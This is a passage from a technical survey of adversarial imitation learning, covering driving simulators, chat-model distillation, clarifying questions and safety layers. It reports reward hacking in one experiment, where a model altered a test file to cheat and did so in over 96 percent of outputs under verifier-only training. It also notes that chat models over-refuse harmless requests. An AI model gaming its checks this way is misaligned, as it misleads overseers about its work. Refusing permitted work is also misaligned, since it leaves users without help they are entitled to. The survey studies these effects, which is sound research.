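The policy has no information about where its code came from. If it brakes only when the code signals braking, it will drive into the path of a crossing car in some of the runs in step 2. No recorded driver does that, so the discriminator gives those runs a low reward, and the policy learns to respond to the road. Once the policy no longer uses the code to decide when to brake, the penalty in step 3 removes the unnecessary information from the code.

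This combination should work better for rare braking than GAIL alone. Step 1 includes every recorded instance of braking in training, even if the policy no longer brakes on its own. In step 2, the policy then only has to learn when to use an action it has already learned. It can't learn this if the simulator never produces a crossing car.

Igl and colleagues first tested RTC on a problem in which the expert headed for one of two slowly moving goals and chose one of them 75 percent of the time. RTC matched this preference much better than GAIL did and followed the goals more accurately. The version with an encoder and no random codes matched the preference well but had trouble following goals whose movement it could not predict.

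The main test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 487,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic. The other road users replayed their recorded movements. In the table, the distance error is the average gap between the recorded path and the closest of 16 simulated ones, so a low value means that at least one simulated path was close to the person's. The last column uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how far the imitators and the people traveled.

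| Method | Recordings with a collision | Time off the road | Distance error | Divergence in distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.16% | 0.68% | – | – |
| GAIL | 5.39% | 0.89% | 1.34 m | 0.0038 |
| InfoGAIL, discrete code | 4.82% | 0.84% | 1.35 m | 0.0040 |
| Encoder without random codes | 35.08% | 1.83% | 1.12 m | 0.0025 |
| RTC, discrete code | 4.21% | 0.74% | 1.12 m | 0.0026 |
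| RTC, continuous code | 4.23% | 0.68% | 1.15 m | 0.0022 |

The GAIL and InfoGAIL policies here use a variant that can calculate how each action changes the simulation, and they were also trained on a cloning objective. The encoder without random codes covered the human paths as well as any method in the table, but it collided in more than a third of the recordings. Igl and colleagues attribute the collisions to codes that contained information such as when to brake or start driving. RTC kept the coverage and removed most of the collisions, though it still collided 3.6 times as often as the human drivers.

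These measures don't show how much rare caution RTC preserved. If the last column is in nats, even the best value, 0.0022, is consistent with the complete loss of a behavior that occurs on 0.6 percent of drives. The column also pools all scenes, so an imitator that stops the right number of times but in the wrong places can score well. Igl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since they matched behavior overall but not behavior given what was happening around the car.

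A different solution is to let the imitator choose its code based on the current traffic. *Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate network, the selector, to decide whether to change lanes left or right or stay in the lane. The discriminator judges the state, the action and the chosen maneuver together, so a badly timed lane change can count as unrealistic. The researchers used the Interstate 80 recordings, labeled the maneuvers by rule and took 50 trajectories of each. As with the balanced labels in Ess-InfoGAIL, the data therefore no longer show how often people choose each maneuver.

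### What current simulators are scored on

Researchers now compare traffic simulators mainly on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which uses the same recordings. A simulator receives one second of real traffic and produces 32 possible eight-second continuations, with up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable these continuations make what really happened.

The 2025 version covers ten features. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept moving as they are. The other three are distance to the edge of the road, leaving the road and running red lights. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more in the total because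 they are critical to safety.

Near misses therefore affect the score through distance and time to collision. The benchmark doesn't measure yielding or hesitation directly. Slowing to let another car go first changes the speed, acceleration and distance scores a little, but so does slowing for any other reason. Unlike pooled comparisons, the benchmark scores each recorded scene separately, so an imitator can't make up for failing to brake in one scene by braking needlessly in another.

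Rare behavior is hard to detect with so few samples. If a driver would pause on 1 percent of approaches, a perfect simulator has only a 28 percent chance of producing even one pause in 32 continuations. Averaging scores across scenes can also favor dropping the pause. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score for a scene is the probability the simulator gave to the driver's actual choice:

| Simulator | Score in 99 scenes without a pause | Score in 1 scene with a pause | Average |
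|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses at the human rate of 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 |
| Never pauses | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |

The simulator that never pauses gets the higher score. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would reverse the result, because this simulator gives pauses zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The effect may be smaller in the real benchmark, which combines many time steps and features. It matters more when developers train on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes a simulator by reinforcement learning with the benchmark's score as the reward, so training does little to preserve any behavior that the score undervalues.

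As of September 2025, an adversarial imitator led that year's results. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified a reason GAIL becomes unstable in heavy traffic. If two neighboring cars collide, an ordinary discriminator rates the whole scene as unrealistic and lowers the reward of a third car that did nothing wrong. Their discriminator judges each car against the map and against each neighbor separately, leaving out how the neighbors interact with one another. They start from a cloned policy and keep a cloning term in the objective during adversarial training, which should preserve some learning signal for recorded actions that the policy no longer takes. They avoid hand-written penalties like those in RAIL, which they say can introduce bias and miss the complexity of human driving.

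| Simulator | Overall score | Motion | Interaction | Map and signals | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.492 | 0.815 | 0.918 | 1.42 m |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.920 | 1.29 m |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.493 | 0.813 | 0.918 | 1.33 m |
| SMART-tiny, cloning only | 0.7814 | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.915 | 1.39 m |

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces SMART-R1. Like the other two fine-tuned models, SMART-R1 builds on SMART, a cloned model that predicts traffic one small movement at a time. For comparison, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a widely used simulator based on hand-written rules.

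Even a perfect simulator would have an overall score below 1, because people vary and it has to spread its probability over several continuations. A score of 0.79 therefore does not mean that a simulator is 79 percent human. The gap between cloning alone and the best adversarial method is only 0.005. The collision score is easier to interpret. When the recorded cars did not collide, it is roughly the share of simulated cars that also did not. In a test by Guo and colleagues, adversarial training raised the collision score from 0.967 to 0.984, which would cut simulated collisions by about half.

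DecompGAIL's distance error, however, was 1.42 meters, worse than the purely cloned model's 1.39. Igl and colleagues interpret a higher error as a sign of poorer coverage of human behavior. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher error to an objective that matches distributions of features instead of minimizing distances. Both explanations fit the data, and a small loss of variety would not show in the overall score.

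Choosing a driver model by its realism score can also mean choosing one that collides more often. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving with policies that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. The SMART model scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but had a worse collision rate.

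The benchmark scores only selected road users and favors those that stay in view long enough to measure. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations for every moving road user. *ECoSim* (2026) deliberately generates unusual behavior by giving a simulated car a code that describes what another car did in a similar situation. Matching the situations reduces the risk that the code contradicts the scene. Neither approach counts how often a driver yields when it could have gone first, and the event rates would not include a failure to yield that ends without a crash or violation.

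## Asking, hedging and declining in language models

The driving benchmarks don't measure how often a car yields. Caution is easier to count in text because it appears in the wording of a reply. A language model can ask what the user meant, hedge an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not certain", or decline to answer. In imitation learning terms, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply.

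Researchers have mostly studied cautious replies in language models trained without a discriminator, and studies of adversarial imitation in language models have not counted such replies. To connect the two topics, suppose a human assistant receives many requests that could each mean two things. The assistant usually picks the likelier meaning and answers, but on 1 percent of these requests asks which one the user meant.

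### Early text generators

*TextGAIL* (2020) adapted GAIL to text by treating the prompt as the state and the complete text as the action. The discriminator gives one reward for the whole text. With a vocabulary of many thousands of words, trial and error rarely produces text worth rewarding, so *TextGAIL* also trains the generator on human-written examples.

By then, there was evidence that adversarial training made generated text less varied. Language models pick each word at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favor likelier words. Low temperatures give better but more uniform text, so *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared models over a range of temperatures. On every measure it used, models trained by maximum likelihood, the equivalent of behavior cloning, offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than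 GANs. Lowering the temperature of a likelihood model therefore improved its text with less loss of variety than switching to a GAN.

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap between GANs and likelihood training. Its model did slightly better than likelihood training on one measure of quality and diversity, but another measure suggested that the likelihood model's samples were more diverse. The paper likens lowering the sampling temperature to truncation, the technique that removed Black faces from generated images.

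Lowering the sampling temperature makes rare replies rarer. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it asks or answers, and asking has a probability of 1 percent at a temperature of 1. The model then asks 0.32 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.01 percent of the time at 0.5. None of these early experiments tested whether cautious sentences disappeared.

### Distilling a chat model with a discriminator

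Adversarial training returned as a way to copy large chat models. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation, or GAD, for teachers that supply only text and no probabilities. Their main teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and their students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training starts by cloning the teacher's replies to about 200,000 prompts, while the discriminator also learns. It then repeats these steps:

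1. The student writes eight replies to a prompt.
2. The discriminator, a language model with an added output for a score, rates each reply.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely.
4. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply to that prompt higher than the student's.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the largest student scored 52.1 on the main test, compared with 50.6 after cloning alone and 51.7 for the teacher.

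Ye and colleagues tested mode coverage only on toy data. The teacher chose among ten outputs with several peaks of probability, and the student was a single bell curve. The cloned student spread over all the outputs, while the GAD student concentrated on peaks it could reach. Ye and colleagues consider this concentration useful for distillation. But the toy student had to compromise because a single bell curve can't fit several peaks, the same limitation that affected the policy steering around a tree. A language model can represent both asking and answering, so the toy result doesn't establish that GAD drops rare replies.

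Reply length gives a hint of whether real models stop asking questions and refusing, since those replies tend to be short. On one set of test prompts, the teacher's replies averaged 149 tokens (words or parts of words), while the 14-billion-parameter student's averaged 151 after cloning and 263 after GAD. The increase after GAD could mean that the student had stopped asking and refusing, or only that it had become wordier.

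The evaluation may also have favored students that ask fewer questions. The instructions to GPT-4o mentioned helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and Ye and colleagues kept each student's highest-scoring version, provided its replies were not too long. Clarifying questions contain little detail and refusals usually contain none.

### What later experiments measured about diversity

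*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses adversarial training to teach reasoning from examples of finished answers. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. In early versions the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, so half of the critic's examples now come from a store of past answers. On poetry, the largest model's poems beat the expert's in 25 percent of comparisons, against 5.9 percent after cloning. The reported results cover quality and accuracy but not how varied the poems were.

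In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of a model's outputs. They asked the model for a credible research abstract without naming a field, while all the real examples were biomedical. In one run, the judge was a frozen copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 with knowledge of the field and a real abstract for comparison. The model learned to fool it, and 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. In the other run, the judge kept learning. Nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their diversity fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

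Their measure was the average distance between pairs of abstracts, calculated from numerical representations of meaning. It immediately reveals a collapse onto oysters. But content found in 1 percent of the texts appears in only about 2 percent of the pairs, so losing it hardly changes the average.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a discriminator with a verifier, a test of whether an output succeeds. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two:

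reward = (1 if the output passes, otherwise 0) × D

For stories, the verifier was a language model that compared each story with a human one. Training on the verifier alone gave more than half of the model's stories an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the stories much closer to the human mix on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. Damani and colleagues explain that a discriminator can recognize features that a model uses unusually often, so overuse lowers the reward.

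That protection is weaker against underuse. An ominous tone in half of the stories gives the discriminator evidence in every batch. If the model dropped a feature that appears in 1 percent of human stories, a sample of 200 would lose only about two examples, and the average distance from the human stories would change by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another VARL experiment comes closer to measuring the loss of a minority behavior, although the behavior was cheating. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target and return its solution with a test file, which it could alter to cheat. About 10 percent of the demonstrations contained this cheating, so a perfect imitator would cheat about 10 percent of the time. After training with VARL, the model cheated about 1 percent of the time. Training the same starting model on the verifier alone led to cheating more than 96 percent of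 the time.

Damani and colleagues present the low rate of cheating as a success, and it is one for anyone who wants honest solutions. But the model cheated less often than the demonstrators did, so it imitated them imperfectly. An ideal discriminator would start to favor cheating once the rate fell below that of the demonstrations, but nothing seems to have raised it again in this run. The discriminator may not be responsible, because the cloned model that VARL started from already cheated little. Still, if 10 percent of demonstrators had asked a question instead of cheating, the same training might have removed most of the questions.

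*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) mentions refusals only in a hypothetical example, where an "unhelpful refusal" is one of the student's possible failures. None of these five papers reports a count of refusals, hedges or clarifying questions among its main results. These behaviors would be simple to measure in distillation, since the teacher's replies are already on file. An evaluator could label the teacher's and student's replies to the same prompts and compare the rates. A behavior that occurs in 1 percent of replies would appear about five times in a typical test set of 500 prompts, so the comparison would need several thousand prompts or a set chosen to be ambiguous.

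### What a question earns during adversarial training

All five methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. The standard form then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the student asks on 1 percent of ambiguous requests and each group has eight replies, 92 percent of groups contain no question. Those groups give no information about whether asking is better than answering.

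In a group with one question and seven answers that all get the same score, a higher-scoring question gets a normalized reward of √7, or about 2.65, however large the difference in scores. At the junction, the reward for a pause grew as pauses became rarer, which made up for a little of their scarcity, but normalization can remove even that effect. Cai and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, but their reward never exceeds 1.

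Ma and colleagues change the discriminator's training data. In ordinary GAD, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest replies, so it can forget failures that the student has stopped producing for the moment. Their method takes half of each batch from earlier replies. They prove that the ideal score for a reply y to a prompt x is

score(x, y) = log[ P_teacher(y | x) / P_negative(y | x) ] + a constant for that prompt

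where P_negative is the mixture of student replies in the discriminator's training data. Across two student models and three judges, the method raised average quality scores by 1 to 2 percentage points over GAD. It also made the discriminator's accuracy steadier.

The formula can weaken the correction for a rare reply just after the student has mostly stopped giving it. Suppose the teacher asks on 1 percent of ambiguous requests, and the student's rate has just fallen from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. Asking scores 4.6 higher than answering when the batch contains only fresh replies, but only 0.69 higher when half of the batch comes from before the drop. The effect is temporary because the store of replies covers about 16 training steps. GRPO's normalization also reduces the effect because it removes much of the difference in size between the two scores.

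Rules outside the discriminator could discourage caution more strongly. In VARL, an output that fails the verifier earns no reward, so declining a task that has a correct answer earns nothing, even if the demonstrators sometimes declined. Bou and colleagues give zero reward to any reply that lacks the required format and exclude it from the judge's training. A model could therefore earn a reward for a clarifying question only if it put the question where its answer should be.

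*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* labels a policy's output as a good example if its final answer matches the expert's and as a bad one if it doesn't. It avoids labeling outputs only by whether they came from the expert or the policy, because such labels teach the critic to recognize style instead of good reasoning. An output that declines to answer where the expert answered would be a bad example, even if the model had no sound basis for an answer.

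### How often models check what the user meant

Measurements of caution come from models trained by methods other than adversarial imitation learning. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studies grounding, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then classified the human and generated messages.

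Clarifying questions resolve a possible misunderstanding, follow-ups ask for more information, and acknowledgments only signal that the listener has understood. The last column is GPT-3.5's rate divided by the human rate, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Conversations | Kind of message | People | GPT-3.5 | Model's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 39% |
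| Emotional support | Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 1.1% | 8% |
| Emotional support | Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| English lessons | Follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% | 96% |
| English lessons | Acknowledgment | 16.6% | 5.7% | 34% |
| English lessons | Clarifying question | 3.8% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Persuasion | Follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% | 20% |
| Persuasion | Acknowledgment | 6.1% | 1.8% | 29% |
| Persuasion | Clarifying question | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

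In all three settings, clarifying questions were the rarest of these messages among people, and the model's rate for them was the furthest below the human rate. That fits the idea that rare cautious behavior disappears first, but rarity doesn't explain the other rows. Teachers acknowledged more often than they followed up, yet GPT-3.5 followed up at nearly the teachers' rate and acknowledged only a third as often as they did. The persuasion figure is based on perhaps three human questions. GPT-3.5 also wasn't trained to imitate these people, so the table only shows that the model differs from them, which is weaker evidence than a drop from training data to trained model would be.

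To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, clones example replies. It had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding matched people's. The second, preference training, uses pairs of replies with one marked as better, and makes the better kind more likely. As it continued, when the model used each kind of message matched people's usage less and less. But the rate of clarifying questions did not fall. It was 0.5 percent before preference training and 0.9 percent after, a difference within the margin of error.

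They found more support in existing Llama models trained on human feedback. The rates of the three kinds of message fell by an average of 7 percent after PPO, which trains on a model's own replies with a learned reward, and by 12 percent after DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. These declines are much smaller than the gaps in the table, so preference training seems to account for only part of those gaps.

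In the preference data used for Mistral, 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. An AI system made those judgments, so the figures don't measure human raters' preferences. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people judging a single exchange may favor an immediately relevant answer, whereas the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation.

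In a later study of real chat logs, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2 percent of their turns, and users in 6 percent. The paper summarizes this as models clarifying a third as often as humans. But this compares assistants with users, who have different jobs. In a separate dataset where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2 percent of turns.

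The logs contain better evidence that the models asked too few questions. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with a model, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. However, the models and the human assistants were given different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

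### Newer models ask more, but unevenly

Tests published in 2026 suggest that models no longer all ask questions at a similarly low rate. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models multi-step office tasks and counted the sessions in which each model asked the user a question. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none, though with 100 sessions Gemini's true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. In the sessions where Claude asked, it asked one question, while GPT-5.2 often asked several. Claude did better than GPT-5.2, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute that to how they asked questions.

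*LHAW* (2026) assessed the questions models asked when instructions left out necessary information. Among trials with at least one question, a language-model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent and Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to identify which of several things a description referred to. GPT-5-mini asked for clarification on 13 percent of items, the largest Qwen model on 24 percent and a small Qwen model on fewer than 0.1 percent.

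GPT-5-mini tended to ask questions about the items it found harder. When it had to answer without asking, it was right on 71 percent of the items it later asked about, compared with 91 percent overall. An imitator can match a person's rate of asking without this connection to difficulty, just as a driving model can brake as often as a person does but at the wrong moments. In the 2023 experiment, for example, Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary. Its rate of clarifying questions in emotional support rose from 0 to 1.2 percent, but the timing of those questions matched people's no better than chance. Its follow-ups rose to 42 percent of messages, compared with 28 percent for people.

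All of these models now have successors, so the rates describe only their generation. The rates still show that modern training does not always stop models from asking questions.

### Declining questions that have no answer

Some questions have no definite answer because nobody knows it, the question rests on a false premise, or the question leaves out something essential. Declining is the right response whenever such a question appears.

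*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. Larger models were little better at declining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced the rate of declining by an average of 24 percent, even in mathematics and science, the subjects the fine-tuning targeted.

The way developers reward reasoning is a plausible explanation, though the benchmark did not test it. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and declining scores 0, so guessing never scores worse on average than declining. If a wrong answer lost 1 point instead, declining would be better whenever the chance of being right was below 50 percent. Even if no unanswerable questions appear in training, the model can learn to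 guess at hard questions and then do the same with unanswerable ones.

Such training may make a model decline less often without removing the information it needs to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to decline when it isn't. A discriminator that receives only the final answer has no access to that internal representation. It could teach a student to write "I'm not certain" as often as people do without making the phrase more likely when the student is uncertain.

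### Disliked caution and rewarded caution

Adversarial imitation and reinforcement learning from human feedback share features that discourage rare replies. In both, the model learns from replies it has produced, so a reply it never produces receives no reward. Both also usually penalize moving away from the starting model, using a reverse KL divergence that increases only slightly when a rare reply disappears. With the penalty weight of 0.001 that Ye and colleagues used, giving up a behavior that the starting model shows 1 percent of the time lowers the reward by only 0.00001.

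Learning from its own replies can't be the whole reason a model stops asking, since DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and reduced grounding in the Llama models more than PPO did. The direction of the reward also matters. Cai and colleagues derive the policy that best balances a fixed reward r against the penalty:

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β is the penalty weight, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this formula to a model that initially asks for clarification on 1 percent or 50 percent of ambiguous requests.

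| Reward for asking minus reward for answering | Final rate, starting from 1% | Final rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −5β | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| −2β | 0.14% | 12% |
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| +2β | 7% | 88% |
| +5β | 60% | 99% |

At this optimum, a behavior that starts at 1 percent stays there if the reward does not penalize it and becomes common if the reward favors it enough. With β at 0.001, a difference of 5β is 0.005 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so even a slight dislike of questions among raters would remove nearly all questions. The same would hold for hedging if raters prefer confident answers, although none of these experiments isolates how raters react to expressed uncertainty. Real training seldom reaches the optimum, and normalization changes the reward scale, but the sign of the reward still determines whether a behavior becomes more or less common.

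A discriminator penalizes hedging only if it helps distinguish the student from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators hedge, hedging can help the student match them. In distillation, however, the demonstrator is another language model. If GPT-5-Chat's training made it less likely to ask questions, a student that copies it perfectly will also be less likely to ask them.

Once the student asks questions as often as the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator stops favoring them, but a fixed reward for caution continues to encourage more. Only the penalty or a competing reward limits the increase.

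Refusals were rare in the text that chat models first learned from, but they did not disappear, because developers trained the models to decline dangerous requests, using examples of refusals and rewards for giving them. As a result, models can refuse far more often than people do in ordinary writing, and they sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model that refuses too readily may still almost never ask what an ambiguous request means, if its training rewarded refusals but not questions.

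## Adding caution from outside: safety layers and imitators that ask

Two designs deliberately add caution to imitators, much as developers added refusals to chat models. One overrides any action that could lead to a harm its engineers have specified. The other hands control to the demonstrator when the imitator is unsure what the demonstrator would do. Both have a proven limit on harm, whereas reward penalties and CVaR terms only discourage it. Neither design requires anyone to label the rare modes.

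### Moving each action into a safe set

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, place a safety layer between a GAIL policy and the car it drives. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, here a forward and a sideways acceleration.
2. The program works out a set of actions that it can prove safe in the current state.
3. The safety layer leaves a safe proposal unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a nearby safe action.

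An action counts as safe if it leaves the car at least one later maneuver that avoids every collision, whatever the other drivers do. The test is whether the following quantity is at most zero:

w(s, a) = min over the car's later maneuvers, max over the others' actions and over time:  d

Here d is a safety cost that is positive in a collision. In the driving tests, d is minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge, so w = −3 means the car can stay three meters clear even in the worst case. The later maneuvers come from a short list of emergency stops and swerves.

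No program can check infinitely many actions, so the method divides them into a grid of boxes. One version tests the center of each box and uses a proven limit on how fast w can change. If w is −3 at the center and changes by at most 2 per unit of acceleration, every action within 1.5 units of the center is safe. The method counts the box as safe only if all its actions are within that distance.

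Adversarial training also needs the probability density of the action that the car finally takes, because the reinforcement learning step uses it to update the policy. Moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe one would pile up probability on the edge of the safe set, where an ordinary density doesn't exist. Geiger and Straehle instead shift and rescale each unsafe box onto the nearest safe box. Every final action then has a limited number of possible origins, and its density is a sum over them:

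p_final(a) = Σ_k p_policy(g_k⁻¹(a)) · |det J_k(a)|

The function g_k maps box k to its destination, and the sum covers the boxes whose destination contains a. The last factor, computed from the derivatives of the inverse mapping, corrects for any stretching or shrinking. Suppose accelerations from −1 to 0 are safe, and the layer moves the boxes from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 onto that range. A final acceleration of −0.3 could have come from an original value of −0.3, 0.7 or 1.7. The boxes are the same size, so no correction is needed, and the density at −0.3 is the sum of the policy's densities at those three values.

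The program stores the fallback maneuver that makes each safe action safe. If it later finds no fully safe box, it carries out the stored maneuver. A car that starts with one safe action therefore stays safe for the whole planning period. This guarantee assumes that the model of the car's motion is correct, other drivers stay within set limits on speed and acceleration, and d covers every harm that matters.

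### Fewer crashes, less exact imitation

Engineers could train an ordinary policy and add the safety layer afterward, which takes less computation. Geiger and Straehle prove that the imitation error can then grow with the square of the run's length, while it grows at most in proportion to the length if the layer is present during training. In their example, a car drifts too close to the vehicle ahead, and the layer sends it onto the side strip. The policy never visited the side strip in training, so it hasn't learned how to leave. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the same risk for filters that often have to correct an unsafe policy.

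Geiger and Straehle tested the methods on about 1,500 car trajectories that drones recorded over highways. The other cars replayed their recorded movements. The distance error is the average gap between the imitator's path and the human driver's over four seconds. A flow is a policy that reshapes a bell curve into a more flexible distribution, which can have several modes.

| Method | Error, bell curve | Crashed or left the road | Error, flow | Crashed or left the road |
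|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.47 | 13% | 0.44 | 11% |
| GAIL with reward penalties | 0.48 | 22% | 0.53 | 11% |
| Layer added after training | 0.60 | 0% | 0.59 | 0% |
| Layer present during training | 0.60 | 0% | 0.57 | 0% |

The layer eliminated crashes, but the distance error was about 30 percent higher than GAIL's. Training with the layer made little difference, so the experiment only slightly supports the theory. The test was also lenient because the researchers removed vehicles once they were behind the imitator, so a needless emergency stop couldn't cause a rear-end collision.

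Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that planning for the worst case can make a car overly cautious, whereas people often find a good balance. The grid is also practical only when an action consists of a few numbers.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

At the hedge, the result depends on the engineers' model of the road. If the model allows for another car pulling out from behind it, driving on at full speed may leave no way to avoid that car, so the layer slows the vehicle even if the policy has lost the pause. If the model includes only vehicles that the sensors detect, the road appears clear and the layer changes nothing.

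At an open junction where the driver occasionally pauses for no recorded reason, both pausing and going may count as safe. The layer then changes neither, and GAIL's correction for missing pauses remains as weak as before. The driver who sometimes tests the brakes on an empty road is a harder problem. The fallback maneuvers include an emergency stop, so the guarantee assumes that the brakes work, and a brake test guards against that assumption being wrong.

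### Turning disagreement into a question

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues do not specify any harms. Their imitator considers many possible models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every action. It weights the models by their initial plausibility and by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's choices. At each step it does the following:

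1. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the imitator at the open junction has two equally plausible models, one in which the driver never pauses and one in which the driver pauses on 10 percent of approaches.

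| Action | Model without pauses | Model with pauses | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Pause | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the driver | – | – | 10% |

The car asks the driver for help on the disputed 10 percent of approaches. If the second model is right, the driver pauses at only 10 percent of those requests. The car therefore pauses on only 1 percent of all approaches, a tenth of the driver's own rate.

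The first pause rules out the other model, which gave it zero probability. It takes 100 approaches on average for that pause to occur. From then on, the car pauses by itself on 10 percent of approaches.

With α = 0.01, 44 requests in a row without a pause would eliminate the correct model instead. The probability of this is 0.9^44, or about 1 percent. The car would then never pause or ask again, because it learns only from choices the driver makes. If the driver really never pauses, the car needs the same 44 requests, spread over about 440 approaches, to rule out the wrong model.

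Asking works better when the situation is rare. If one model predicts that the driver always pauses at the hedge and the other predicts that the driver never does, no action has a positive probability under both models. The car is then certain to ask, and a single answer shows which model is right.

### What the theorem promises

Cohen and colleagues assume that the models include the true demonstrator, with initial weight w, and that α is smaller than w. The theorem on harmful events also assumes that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The results don't require the environment to restart, so they cover tasks such as driving, where a crash can't be undone.

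With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among those that the imitator keeps. In the junction example, this is 98 percent, consistent with the 1 percent chance of losing the correct model. If r_t is the probability of asking at step t and N is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of r_t³ over all time ≤ S,  where S = N · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The rate of asking must therefore fall toward zero, but the total number of requests can be infinite. For example, an imitator that asks with probability t^−0.4 at step t satisfies a bound of this kind and makes about 6,600 requests in its first million steps.

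For the main theorem, let P be the probability of a harmful event within t steps under the demonstrator, and P′ its probability under the imitator while the true model is among those kept. The proof gives

P′ · exp(−(t²S/P′)^(1/3)) ≤ P

P′ approaches zero as P does, but extremely slowly. In the junction example, S is 120 million, although the sum of r_t³ would average only about 0.44 if the driver never paused. Even for a single crossing, the inequality rules nothing out unless P is below about 10^−214. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible in principle, but its numbers are useless for setting a safety standard for cars.

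### Whether the limit covers a missing precaution

One step in the proof is more informative than the final bound. It shows that as long as the imitator keeps the true model, it takes each action at most 1 + r_t times as often as the demonstrator would. At the junction, the imitator drops nine tenths of the pauses, so the share of approaches made without a pause rises from 90 to 99 percent, which is 1.1 times the driver's rate. If collisions happen only on those approaches, their probability also rises by at most a tenth. The guarantee covers harm from an omission because leaving out one action means taking another more often.

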